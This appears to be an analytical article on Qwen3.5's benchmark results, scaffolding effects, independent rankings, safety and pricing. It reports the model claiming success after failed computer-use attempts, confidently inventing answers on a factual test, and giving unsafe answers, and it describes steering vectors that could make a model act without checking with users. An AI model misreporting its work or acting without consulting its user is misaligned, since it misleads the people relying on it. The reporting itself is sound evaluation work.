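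The Thunderbird example shows the more awkward problem, which is that the model can report success after a failed attempt, so the user has to check every result. In February 2026, Qwen3.5 was therefore usable for tasks that are easy to check and reverse, such as collecting figures from several websites into a table, but a poor choice for paying bills unattended. Alibaba's demonstrations, in which the model fills in Excel sheets and works through several steps on a desktop, show successful cases.

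Computer-use agents are also slow. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of their speed, cites earlier research in which agents took longer than people on OSWorld tasks. At each step the model must process a screenshot and usually write out some reasoning, whereas a practised person clicks through a familiar menu in a second or two.

### Where the scores stand now

The best evidence that Qwen3.5 could do much better comes from NorthCUA, which trained three Qwen3.5 models further in stages and tested them on OSWorld-Verified after each stage. The first row gives Qwen's published scores for the original models, which may have been measured in a slightly different set-up.

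| Version | 9B | 35B-A3B | 397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 | 41.8 | 54.5 | 62.2 |
| After broad training on screen use | 68.7 | 68.3 | 75.8 |
| After about 3,000 long, verified examples | 76.1 | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.9 | 85.3 | 88.6 |

The broad training used more than 100,000 recorded attempts and about 40,000 examples of locating controls. For the last stage, NorthCUA prepared roughly 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks. Specialised training raised the 9B model's score to nearly 17 points above that of the original 397B model, which has more than 40 times as many parameters. The large model's score on ScreenSpot Pro also rose, from 65.6 to 93.3 before the reinforcement learning. It located 92.1% of the controls less than 16 pixels wide or high. The visual tokens evidently already contained enough detail, but the original model had not learned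 to make full use of it.

Even the adapted model has trouble with tasks that span several websites. On WebArena-Verified, a set of tasks on simulated websites, it completed 76.3% of the single-site tasks but only 17 of the 48 (35.4%) that require moving between sites.

Other models have also overtaken the original Qwen3.5 on OSWorld-Verified. Alibaba's hosted Qwen 3.7 Plus had a verified score of 73.3% in May 2026. By early August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, and an agent system from the company Intelligence Indeed led the full leaderboard with 90.2%. NorthCUA lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%. All four scores are above the human score of 72.4%.

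Because top scores now leave little room for improvement, developers have moved on to OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 longer tasks whose parts depend on one another. In NorthCUA's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, completing 41.7% of the tasks in full and scoring 77.9% with partial credit. The adapted Qwen3.5 completed 30.6% and scored 66.8% with partial credit. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task. This is presumably a partial-credit score, because OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7% on the same page, which is close to NorthCUA's partial-credit score of 62.7% for that model and far above the 27.3% of tasks it completed in full.

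## How did it score against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro?

In Alibaba's own tests of February 2026, Qwen3.5 came close to the three US models on language tasks but rarely beat all of them. Alibaba Cloud's launch post lists 40 language tests. Qwen3.5 scored higher than all three models on 5, lower than all three on 11, and in between on the other 24. It was strongest at following instructions and searching the web, and weakest at competition mathematics, competitive programming and very hard questions answered without tools.

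### The overall count

The five tests it won are IFBench and MultiChallenge (following instructions), HLE with tools and BrowseComp (finding things out with a search engine), and NOVA-63 (a multilingual test). Against each rival separately, it lost more often than it won:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on which Qwen3.5 scored higher | 15 | 13 | 17 | – |
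| Tests on which Qwen3.5 scored lower | 25 | 27 | 23 | – |
| Average of all 40 scores | 72.3 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 71.6 |

The averages are much closer than the win counts because many of Qwen3.5's losses are small and a few of its wins are large. In the comparison with Claude, two instruction tests account for most of this effect. Without them, Qwen3.5 would trail by an average of one point instead of 0.2. An average over such different tests is a crude measure, but it suggests that Qwen3.5 was in roughly the same class as its rivals.

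The press mostly reported the wins. RTHK's *Alibaba looks to beat benchmarks with Qwen push* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster, repeated Alibaba's claim that the model beat major US models on several benchmarks. The claim is true, but it leaves out how the model did on the rest. The story also said that the benchmarks Alibaba published "only show" the new model outperforming its predecessor and the US models, which the full table in the launch post contradicts. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* is fairer, reporting that on language tasks the model often beat one of the three but generally not all of them.

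### Instructions, knowledge and mathematics

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (unusual instructions) | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| MultiChallenge (conversations with several turns) | 57.9 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| IFEval (simpler instructions) | 94.8 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 92.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 88.4 |
| HLE (expert questions in many subjects) | 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 28.7 |
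| HLE with tools | 45.5 | 43.4 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| AIME26 (competition mathematics) | 96.7 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| HMMT, November 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as using a certain word exactly three times. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of a conversation, such as remembering that a user is vegetarian when they ask for a dinner menu several messages later. Qwen3.5's 3.4-point lead over Gemini on MultiChallenge is more convincing than its 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.2 on IFBench. It came third on IFEval, an older test with simpler instructions, though all four models scored above 90.

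GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Experts with PhDs get 65% right, according to *BrowseComp Long Context 128k*, a page on the benchmark tracker LLM Stats. Alibaba probably used the 198-question Diamond subset, since its scores for the three US models are identical to the GPQA-Diamond scores in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on its own model. If so, Qwen3.5 leads Claude by about three questions and trails GPT-5.2 by about eight.

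Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. Without tools, Qwen3.5 had the lowest score of the six models in Alibaba's table, which also includes Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking. With tools, it beat all three US models. Tools raised its score by 19.6 points and theirs by 8.3 to 12.6, probably because Qwen3.5 knows fewer obscure facts but is good at looking them up. It also struggled with image questions that require outside knowledge. However, HLE's questions have been public since early 2025, so a model with web access may find the answers online, and Alibaba does not mention blocking pages that contain them.

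Alibaba also tested the models on HLE-Verified, its own revised version of the exam. The revisions do not seem to have favored Qwen3.5. Its score rose by 8.9 points, compared with 7.8 for GPT-5.2, 8.0 for Claude and 10.5 for Gemini, and it still came last of the four with 37.6.

On the mathematics tests taken together, Qwen3.5 was a little behind the US models. AIME26 has only 30 problems, so GPT-5.2's lead of 5.4 points over Qwen3.5 is less than two problems, and Qwen3.5's lead over Gemini is a fifth of a problem, averaged over repeated attempts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 beat Claude on HMMT, a university-run competition for school students. It did on the February 2025 problems (94.8 to 92.9), but Claude did slightly better on the November ones. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, Qwen3.5 scored 80.9, while the three US models scored between 83.3 and 86.3.

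The scores also don't show how many tokens a model uses to reach its answers. *Kimi K2.5* reports that Kimi averaged 25,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15,000, though their scores were nearly equal. Alibaba's table doesn't include token counts for Qwen3.5.

### Writing and repairing code

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
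| SWE-bench Verified (repairing Python projects) | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (other programming languages) | 72.0 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| SecCodeBench (writing secure code) | 68.7 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 68.3 |
| Terminal Bench 2 (tasks on a command line) | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 87.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 83.6 |

In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives the code of a real project and a description of a problem, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Qwen3.5 solved about one more of the 500 problems than Gemini and 22 fewer than Claude. The result does not seem to depend much on the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools and manages its context. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), that model's technical report, gives scores between 72% and 74% on this test with several scaffolds, both with and without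 thinking mode.

Qwen3.5 scored 69.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, according to both the launch post and the model card. A widely read Hugging Face community article on the launch wrongly gives its score as 72.0, "matching GPT-5.2", which is GPT-5.2's own score. Qwen3.5 also scored lower than Qwen3-Max-Thinking on nine of the 40 tests and tied on three, although the article calls it better "across the board".

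Alibaba improved most on Terminal Bench 2, which tests whether a model can use a command line for tasks such as installing software or finding out why a program crashes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 22.5 and Qwen3.5 scored 52.5, 1.5 points behind GPT-5.2's 54.0. But that score for GPT-5.2 may be too low. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) lists it at 62.2 on the same test, which would make the gap 9.7 points. Both figures appear to come from GPT-5.2's highest reasoning setting, since *Kimi K2.5* also lists 54.0 and names that setting, so the difference probably comes from the scaffold.

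### Working with tools

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-Bench (customer service) | 87.1 | 91.6 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| BFCL-V4 (writing correct tool requests) | 63.1 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| VITA-Bench (everyday services such as deliveries) | 38.2 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 49.7 |
| DeepPlanning (plans with many constraints) | 44.6 | 33.9 | 23.3 | 34.3 |
| Tool Decathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 43.8 | 43.5 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
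| MCP-Mark (tasks in services such as GitHub) | 57.5 | 42.3 | 53.9 | 46.1 |

Qwen3.5 came second or third of the four models on all six tests. Claude and GPT-5.2 won three each, but both did poorly on some of the others. GPT-5.2, for example, came last on BFCL-V4 and VITA-Bench. A developer who did not know which kind of tool task to expect could reasonably have chosen Qwen3.5 in February, especially if they needed open weights. It beat Kimi K2.5, the only other open-weight model in the table, by 4.6 to 19.8 points on all six tests.

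Still, Qwen3.5 failed more than half of the tasks on Tool Decathlon and MCP-Mark. These tests are closer to office work than TAU2-Bench, in which the model plays a customer service agent for an airline, a shop or a phone company and another language model plays the customer.

Alibaba says it tested every model on TAU2-Bench with the fixes to the airline tasks that Anthropic proposed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. But the 85.4 Alibaba reports for Gemini is the same score that *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported in December 2025 without mentioning the fixes. Alibaba may have copied an older score instead of testing Gemini again. The airline tasks can lower a model's average a lot. DeepSeek's model scored 63.8 on them, compared with 81.1 on the retail tasks and 96.2 on the telecom tasks. If the fixes raised Gemini's airline score by four points, its average would rise by 1.3 and Qwen3.5 would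 lose its lead.

The set-up also matters on MCP-Mark, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Alibaba shortened web browser results to 32,000 tokens so that a single page could not fill the context window. It reported 53.9 for Gemini and 46.1 for Qwen3.5. DeepSeek tested Gemini in its own version of the environment and got 43.1. Qwen3.5 might therefore be behind Gemini or ahead of it, depending on which Gemini score one uses.

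### One model, two BrowseComp scores

The effect of the scaffold is clearest on BrowseComp, where Alibaba reports two scores for the same model, 69.0 and 78.6. BrowseComp asks for short, obscure facts that are hard to find but easy to check. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 256k* describes the evidence as "scattered across the open web". A question might ask for the title of a scientific paper, given only its year, the town where one author grew up and the subject of another author's thesis. The model may need hundreds of searches, and every page it opens takes up space in its context window.

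Alibaba tried two ways of dealing with a full window:

- With context folding, the software removes the oldest tool results once all the results together reach a set length. Only the results go, so the model can presumably still see which searches it made and what it concluded from them. This gave the score of 69.0.
- With discard-all, the software deletes the whole history of tool calls and starts again with only the original question. This gave 78.6.

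Throwing everything away works better, probably in part because the model can settle on the wrong person or town early in a search, and its old notes then keep misleading it. A restart lets it try again without them. The software doesn't need to know the right answer to decide when to restart, because it does so only when the model has run out of space without answering.

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and 15% incorrectly, and runs out of space on the other 25%. If its chances are the same after a restart, it gets 60% of the unfinished questions right, which adds 15 points. Further restarts add about five more, for a total of 80%. Real gains should be smaller because the unfinished questions are probably harder, but the gains can still be large. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, more than a fifth of the questions exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. Discard-all, which starts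 over once the history fills 80% of the window, raised the model's score from 51.4 to 67.6.

Other developers report similar effects:

| Model | Without context management | With context management |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | – | 69.0 (folding), 78.6 (discard-all) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 (discard-all) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 60.2 (summary), 67.6 (discard-all) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, tested by Moonshot | 37.0 | 57.8 |
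| Gemini 3 Pro, tested by Moonshot | 37.8 | 59.2 |

Alibaba's table lists 65.8 for GPT-5.2, 67.8 for Claude and 59.2 for Gemini, but doesn't show how any of them handled a full context window. The Gemini score matches the one Moonshot reported with context management. The Claude score is ten points above Moonshot's best result for the same model and almost 31 above its worst.

Qwen3.5 leads Claude by 1.2 points with folding and by 10.8 with discard-all, but each comparison is fair only if Claude used the same method. Qwen3.5 trails Kimi K2.5 with folding (69.0 to 74.9) but beats it when both models use discard-all (78.6 to 74.9). This last comparison is the best available, though the two companies may have used different search engines and step limits.

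Grading adds more uncertainty because a second language model decides whether each answer matches the correct one. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on Zhipu's model, found that BrowseComp scores change with the choice of judge and the instructions it receives. Alibaba does not name its judge. The GLM-5 model scored 75.9 by combining the two approaches: the software first hides older results, then starts over if the history still grows too long.

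Restarts also cost money, because the model repeats the same search. DeepSeek's researchers argue that score comparisons should account for computing cost. In their tests, a model that summarised its history and carried on took an average of 364 steps and still did worse than with discard-all. Alibaba doesn't report the number of steps or tokens for either of its scores.

Discard-all doesn't work equally well everywhere. *LoHoSearch* (2026) introduced a harder search test and ran a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with discard-all and an extra step to check the answer. This added 14 points on BrowseComp but less than 7 on the new test, where the model reached only 16.8%. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes how deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn made it fail in coding sessions of more than 100 turns. Discard-all is worth trying for anyone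 using Qwen3.5 as a research assistant, but the model's score of 78.6 is a poor guide to how it will perform in a program that manages its context differently.

### Were these the right opponents?

When Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on 16 February, two of the three US models in its table already had newer models in the same families. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a model mainly for programming, on 5 February. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 the same day, according to The Tech Outlook (2026).

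Qwen3.5 would have looked weaker against the newer models, at least in some areas. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 on Terminal Bench 2, almost 25 points more than Qwen3.5. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 beat every other model on BrowseComp and led the other frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam. Those are the two search tests on which Qwen3.5 beat all three older US models, so it might well have had three wins instead of five.

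Alibaba had a reasonable excuse for leaving out GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had not yet offered it through an API and Alibaba could not easily have run it on 40 tests. It had less excuse for leaving out Claude Opus 4.6, which developers could use from the day it was released. Alibaba was still working on the table around that day or later, since the table includes AIME26, a competition held in February 2026. It could at least have added a column with Anthropic's published scores.

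Some of the rival scores in Alibaba's table seem to come from other companies' reports. On LongBench v2, its scores for all three US models are identical to those in *Kimi K2.5*, which Moonshot marks as its own measurements. Two of the three rival scores on Seal-0, a search test, also match Moonshot's. Elsewhere the two companies disagree. On IMOAnswerBench, for example, Moonshot gives Claude 78.5, below Qwen3.5's 80.9, while Alibaba gives it 84.0. The higher score makes Alibaba's own model look worse, so there is no sign that Alibaba simply picked the lowest score for each rival. But it does not say where each number came from, and leads of a point or two mean very little when the scores come from different laboratories.

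The best models now score much higher on BrowseComp. LLM Reference, a site that tracks model scores, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026 at 91.2 with context management and 90.4 without it.

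## What did outside testers find?

Independent tests confirmed that Qwen3.5 was far better than Alibaba's previous large open model and close to the best open-weight models of February 2026. It ranked behind Kimi K2.5 in these tests, although it beat Kimi K2.5 on all six of Alibaba's own tool tests. Its clearest weakness was factual reliability, because it usually makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one.

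### Third among open models

Artificial Analysis published its results on 17 February, the day after the launch. The version of its Intelligence Index used that month was a weighted average of scores on ten tests: GDPval-AA (office work), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service), Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks), SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), IFBench (following instructions), CritPt (research-level physics), and GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (both expert questions). Agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability each counted for a quarter of the score. The index mainly tests English text, so it barely measures the model's ability with images, video and other languages.

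| | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 29 | 45 | 47 | 50 |
| GDPval-AA rating | 860 | 1,221 | 1,309 | 1,412 |
| AA-Omniscience Index | −48 | −32 | −11 | −1 |
| Output tokens used for the index (millions) | 63 | 86 | 89 | 110 |

Qwen3.5 came third among open-weight models. VentureBeat reported that the best models of any kind had scored about 50 when the index took this form in January, so Qwen3.5 was not far behind the leading US models. This broadly supports Alibaba's description of the model as in the same class as its US rivals but usually a little behind them.

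Qwen3.5 improved most over Qwen3-235B in areas where Alibaba also reported good results. Its score rose by 28 percentage points on IFBench, 27 on Terminal-Bench Hard and 12 on Humanity's Last Exam. It used 86 million output tokens, about 80 million of them for reasoning. The total was higher than its predecessor's but lower than that of either open model ahead of it.

GDPval-AA gives a model office tasks drawn from 44 occupations, such as preparing a presentation or an analysis. The model works with a command line and a web browser, and another AI model compares its finished files with a rival's without knowing which model made which. The results become Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the ratings differ by d, the higher-rated model should win this share of comparisons:

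1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Qwen3.5's 361-point lead over Qwen3-235B implies that it would beat that model about 89% of the time. By the same formula, it would lose to Kimi K2.5 about 62% of the time and to GLM-5 about 75%.

The result against Kimi is the main disagreement with Alibaba's table. One likely reason is that most of Alibaba's tool tests check whether the model made the right requests or left a system in the right state, while GDPval-AA compares whole documents, where layout and judgment also count. For office work, Artificial Analysis's ranking is the better guide because it ran every model in the same scaffold and had no model of its own to promote, though an AI judge may well overrate a polished slide deck.

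### Other rankings and fresh coding problems

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The hosted Qwen3.5-Plus scores 147 points on it, the same as GLM-5 and four more than a Qwen3 model from July 2025. At its release, Qwen3.5-Plus ranked 13th of the 158 models Epoch tracked. When the list had grown to 242 models, Qwen3.5-Plus ranked 83rd, tied with seven others.

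Despite the tie with GLM-5, Qwen3.5-Plus did far worse on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The score is the money it has at the end. Epoch lists GLM-5 at $4,432, Qwen3.5-Plus at $1, and the best model at $16,843. One simulated business is a narrow basis for judging an agent, but the result is more consistent with the GDPval-AA ratings than with Alibaba's tool tests, most of which involve much shorter tasks.

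Another doubt about Alibaba's scores is whether the model had seen the test questions in training. Coding tests with new problems help to answer this. SWE-rebench uses recent GitHub issues. Its February edition covered issues filed between 2 January and 1 March 2026, according to AI Productivity, a news and reviews site. Qwen3.5 was released in the middle of that period, so it can't have trained on the later issues and probably saw few of the earlier ones.

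| Model | Solved on the first try | Solved at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 64.4% | 73.7% |
| GLM-5 | 62.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.9% | 71.9% |

Qwen3.5 came ninth, scoring 16.5 points below the 76.4 that Alibaba reported on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the drop probably comes from harder problems and a different set-up, since GPT-5.2 also scored 15.6 points lower than in Alibaba's table. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost only about 12 points, so Qwen3.5 may have memorised a little of the older test, but this doesn't prove it.

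The exact ranks mean little, because the gap between first and ninth place is only about three tasks. The test had only 57 tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. Qwen3.5 solved 41 of them at least once in five tries (last column), but only about 34 in a typical single try. A developer with good automated tests could therefore gain something by running it several times and keeping a version that passes.

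Developers were divided about open models in general. In the launch-day discussion on Hacker News, one commenter complained that several models with scores like Claude Sonnet 4.5's came nowhere near it in serious work, where they mostly went "in circles". Another agreed that their makers tune them to benchmarks but said they "really do work well". Neither had tested Qwen3.5 at any length. On SWE-rebench, which uses problems from real projects, Qwen3.5 scores within 0.1 points of Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, repairing one issue is a much better-defined task than a week's work on a large program.

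Much of this performance depends on thinking mode. LLMBase's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B (Non-reasoning)*, a page that reproduces scores from Artificial Analysis, lists the model at 51.6 on IFBench with thinking off, compared with the 76.5 Alibaba reported. The GPQA scores are closer, at 86.1 and 88.4. Differences in testing may explain part of each gap, but the 25-point gap on IFBench, which tests instruction following, is large. Before turning thinking off to save time, it is worth checking that the model still follows detailed instructions.

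### Why the score later fell to 34

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the same model at 34. The model had not become worse. The company had changed the test.

The largest change came in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the customer-service and command-line tests with harder ones, revised GDPval-AA and gave agent tasks more weight. It also dropped IFBench because the best models' scores had become too similar. IFBench was one of Qwen3.5's strongest tests and one of the tests where thinking mode seems to help most. Its removal may be why the August page lists the model at 34 with thinking and 33 without.

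According to its version history, Artificial Analysis made more revisions in September, removing GPQA Diamond and adding tests of long business projects and long PDF documents. By November, only four of February's ten tests remained, all in revised form.

| Index version | When in use | Qwen3.5 | Another model on the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 45 | GLM-5: 50 |
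| 4.1.1 | August to September 2026 | 34 | Claude Opus 5: 63 |
| 4.3.2 | September to October 2026 | 18 | Claude Opus 5: 51 |

The last two rows show the effect of a revision alone. At the same setting, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in the August update from Artificial Analysis (2026) and 51 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B*. The top scores similarly fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 was released in January. A model that scored 45 in February is therefore not necessarily better than one that scored 44 in June.

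Scores on the same version can be compared, and they show that Qwen3.5 lost ground to other open-weight models. In February it was five points behind the best of them. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 led with 44 points, ten more than Qwen3.5 scored in August. The June and August versions differ slightly, but the August version tended to raise scores, so the change of version doesn't explain the gap.

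Qwen3.5's GDPval-AA rating of 1,221 predates two changes to the scale. In June, Artificial Analysis reset the scale so that 1,000 represented the performance of human experts, and in September it anchored the scale to a DeepSeek model at 1,600 instead. The 1,221 rating therefore does not mean that Qwen3.5 did better office work than human experts.

### Knowing more without guessing less

The AA-Omniscience results explain much of how Qwen3.5 differs from Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 difficult questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The model has no search engine and is instructed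 to answer only if it is confident.

If c is the number of correct answers, i incorrect, p partly correct and a not attempted, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Qwen3.5's rate was 88%, but this does not mean that 88% of its answers were wrong. The published percentages translate into roughly these results for every 100 questions:

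| | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 30 |
| Incorrect | 70 | 62 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 8 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 22% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 70 of 78, or 90% | 62 of 70, or 88% |
| Omniscience Index | 22 − 70 = −48 | 30 − 62 = −32 |

Qwen3.5 got eight more questions right and about eight fewer wrong because its factual knowledge was broader. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining almost as often as before. If its hallucination rate had stayed at 90%, its index would have been −33, so the lower rate accounts for only about one point of the 16-point improvement.

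Artificial Analysis reported in January that Kimi K2.5 had a hallucination rate of 64%. Together with its index score of −11, that implies about 32 correct and 43 incorrect answers per 100 questions. It answered hardly more questions correctly than Qwen3.5 but gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100. GLM-5 improved on its predecessor by 35 index points, which Artificial Analysis also attributes to declining more questions. Both rivals did better than Qwen3.5 mainly because they declined to answer more often.

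A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index and beat all four models in the comparison, although it would be useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that no model they tested came close to doing so. The index's developers filtered out questions that were easy for leading models. Those that remain are much harder than what most people ask a chatbot, so Qwen3.5 won't be wrong two-thirds of the time in ordinary use.

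When an agent guesses, the guess becomes part of its context, and later steps build on it. The harm depends on whether anything exposes the mistake before the work is finished. If a coding agent invents the name of a setting, the program will probably crash, and the agent can look the name up. If an agent invents a clause number while summarizing a contract, there is no crash to reveal the error, so it stays in the finished document.

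Jackson and colleagues note that models with a poor sense of what they know may use a search engine when they don't need to and fail to use it when they do. They suggest that cautious models suit work with tools even if they know fairly little. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of just 26%, which works out to an index of about −6.

AA-Omniscience doesn't test whether Qwen3.5 would search. In Alibaba's tests, tools raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam more than they raised its US rivals' scores, so it does benefit from looking things up. The sensible precaution is to make the software require a source for every name, date and figure, and check that source before the agent sends or deletes anything, so that the model doesn't decide whether to search.

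Newer models show that language models need not have this weakness. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has a revised set of 3,000 questions, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have hallucination rates of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, 67. These results can't be compared exactly with February's because the questions changed, but that can hardly explain a difference between 4% and 88%.

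### How it handles harmful requests

Qwen3.5 did comparatively well in a Chinese-language safety study. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) examined 9,415 of its responses and compared it with three other Chinese models. Excluding responses with disputed verdicts, the study classed 11.06% of Qwen3.5's responses as unsafe, compared with 12.91% for MiniMax M2.5 and 28.43% for Kimi K2.5. Violations specific enough for someone to act on made up 4.24% of Qwen3.5's responses, 5.88% of MiniMax's and 18.55% of Kimi's.

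Part of the explanation is that Qwen3.5 refused 53% of the requests. But about 89% of its responses were safe, so more than a third of them must have been safe answers rather than refusals. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused much less often than MiniMax and Qwen3.5 and gave substantially more unsafe answers, yet the researchers found that refusal rates alone don't explain the ranking of the four models.

The best result of the four is still one unsafe response in nine, which is too many for a public service with no filter of its own. The study covers the model's responses to harmful requests in Chinese, so a low rate is weak evidence about its behavior in other languages, and even weaker evidence about whether it would mislead its user or exceed its instructions while working as an agent.

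### Turning an agent's initiative up and down

Open weights allow researchers to inspect and change a model's internals, which a hosted service doesn't permit. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) used this access to try to make Qwen3.5-35B-A3B act more or less independently without retraining it. That model is smaller than Qwen3.5-397B-A17B but has the same mix of DeltaNet and full-attention layers.

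Between layers, this model represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers. Yap trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite such a list as a combination of a few "features" out of a catalogue of thousands. Yap then gave the model pairs of prompts, one designed to bring out a trait such as autonomy and the other to suppress it. A simple statistical model, called a probe, learned which features told the two kinds of prompt apart. Translating the probe's weights back into 2,048 numbers gave a steering vector, v, which Yap added to the model's own numbers, x, while it ran:

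x′ = x + αv

The factor α sets the strength of the vectors. Yap tested them in 50 simulated tasks where the model could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without a vector, questions to the user made up 78% of the model's tool calls, and it never ran code. With the autonomy vector at α = 2, questions fell to 5% of calls and running code rose to 48%. The average number of tool calls per task, excluding questions, rose from 0.30 to 2.10. At α = 5, the model stopped calling tools.

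Yap made vectors for five traits. The other four were eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. All five vectors mainly shifted the model between acting and asking, and Yap concludes that a single "agency axis" underlies them. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because Yap counts a task as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, even if it does nothing at all. The vectors for risk and persistence had the largest effects on this measure, but Yap's more detailed results show that they mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions.

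The probe for risk distinguished the prompts as well as the probe for tool use did, and both used the same layer, but only the tool-use vector made the model take more action. A pattern inside a model can therefore predict a behaviour without causing it. Tools that monitor a model's internal state may still be able to use such a pattern, but changing the pattern won't necessarily change what the model does.

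Steering worked when Yap applied it while the model read the prompt, but had no measurable effect when applied only while the model wrote its response. Yap infers that the model decides whether to act or ask while it reads the prompt, and that the DeltaNet memory carries that decision forward. The experiment supports the claim about timing better than the claim about memory, because the full-attention layers also keep information from the prompt and Yap did not test them separately from the DeltaNet memory.

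Yap counted tool calls, not completed tasks, so these results don't show that the steered model did better work. A model that stops asking questions may just make more mistakes on its own. The study also covers only one model, with 50 tasks per setting, and doesn't compare the method with simpler ways of making a steering vector.

It does show how little it takes to change an open model's behaviour. Yap spent about $250 on rented computing, and published the vectors and code. A company could use them to stop an assistant from asking needless questions, but Yap warns that someone could also use them to make a model less likely to check with the user before acting. Steering requires access to the model's internal numbers, so anyone who runs the downloaded weights can do it, but customers of a hosted model can't.

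## What does it cost to run, and do the savings claims hold up?

At launch, Alibaba charged customers outside mainland China $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens for Qwen3.5-Plus, and 50% more for the open model. GPT-5.2 cost roughly four to six times as much per token as Qwen3.5-Plus. Compared with Alibaba's older models, the saving ranged from almost nothing to more than 80%, so the widely reported "60% cheaper" is true only for some comparisons.

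### Two products and several price lists

Artificial Analysis and The Decoder reported different prices because they were describing different products. The $0.60 and $3.60 that Artificial Analysis used are Alibaba's international prices for the open model. The $0.40 and $2.40 in The Decoder's article are the prices of Qwen3.5-Plus, though the article gives them as the price of "the model". Both pairs appear in Alibaba Cloud's *Model list*, which carries the date of the launch:

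| Product and region | Input tokens in the request | Input, per million | Output, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, Singapore and Virginia | Up to 256,000 | $0.40 | $2.40 |
| | 256,000 to 1 million | $1.20 | $7.20 |
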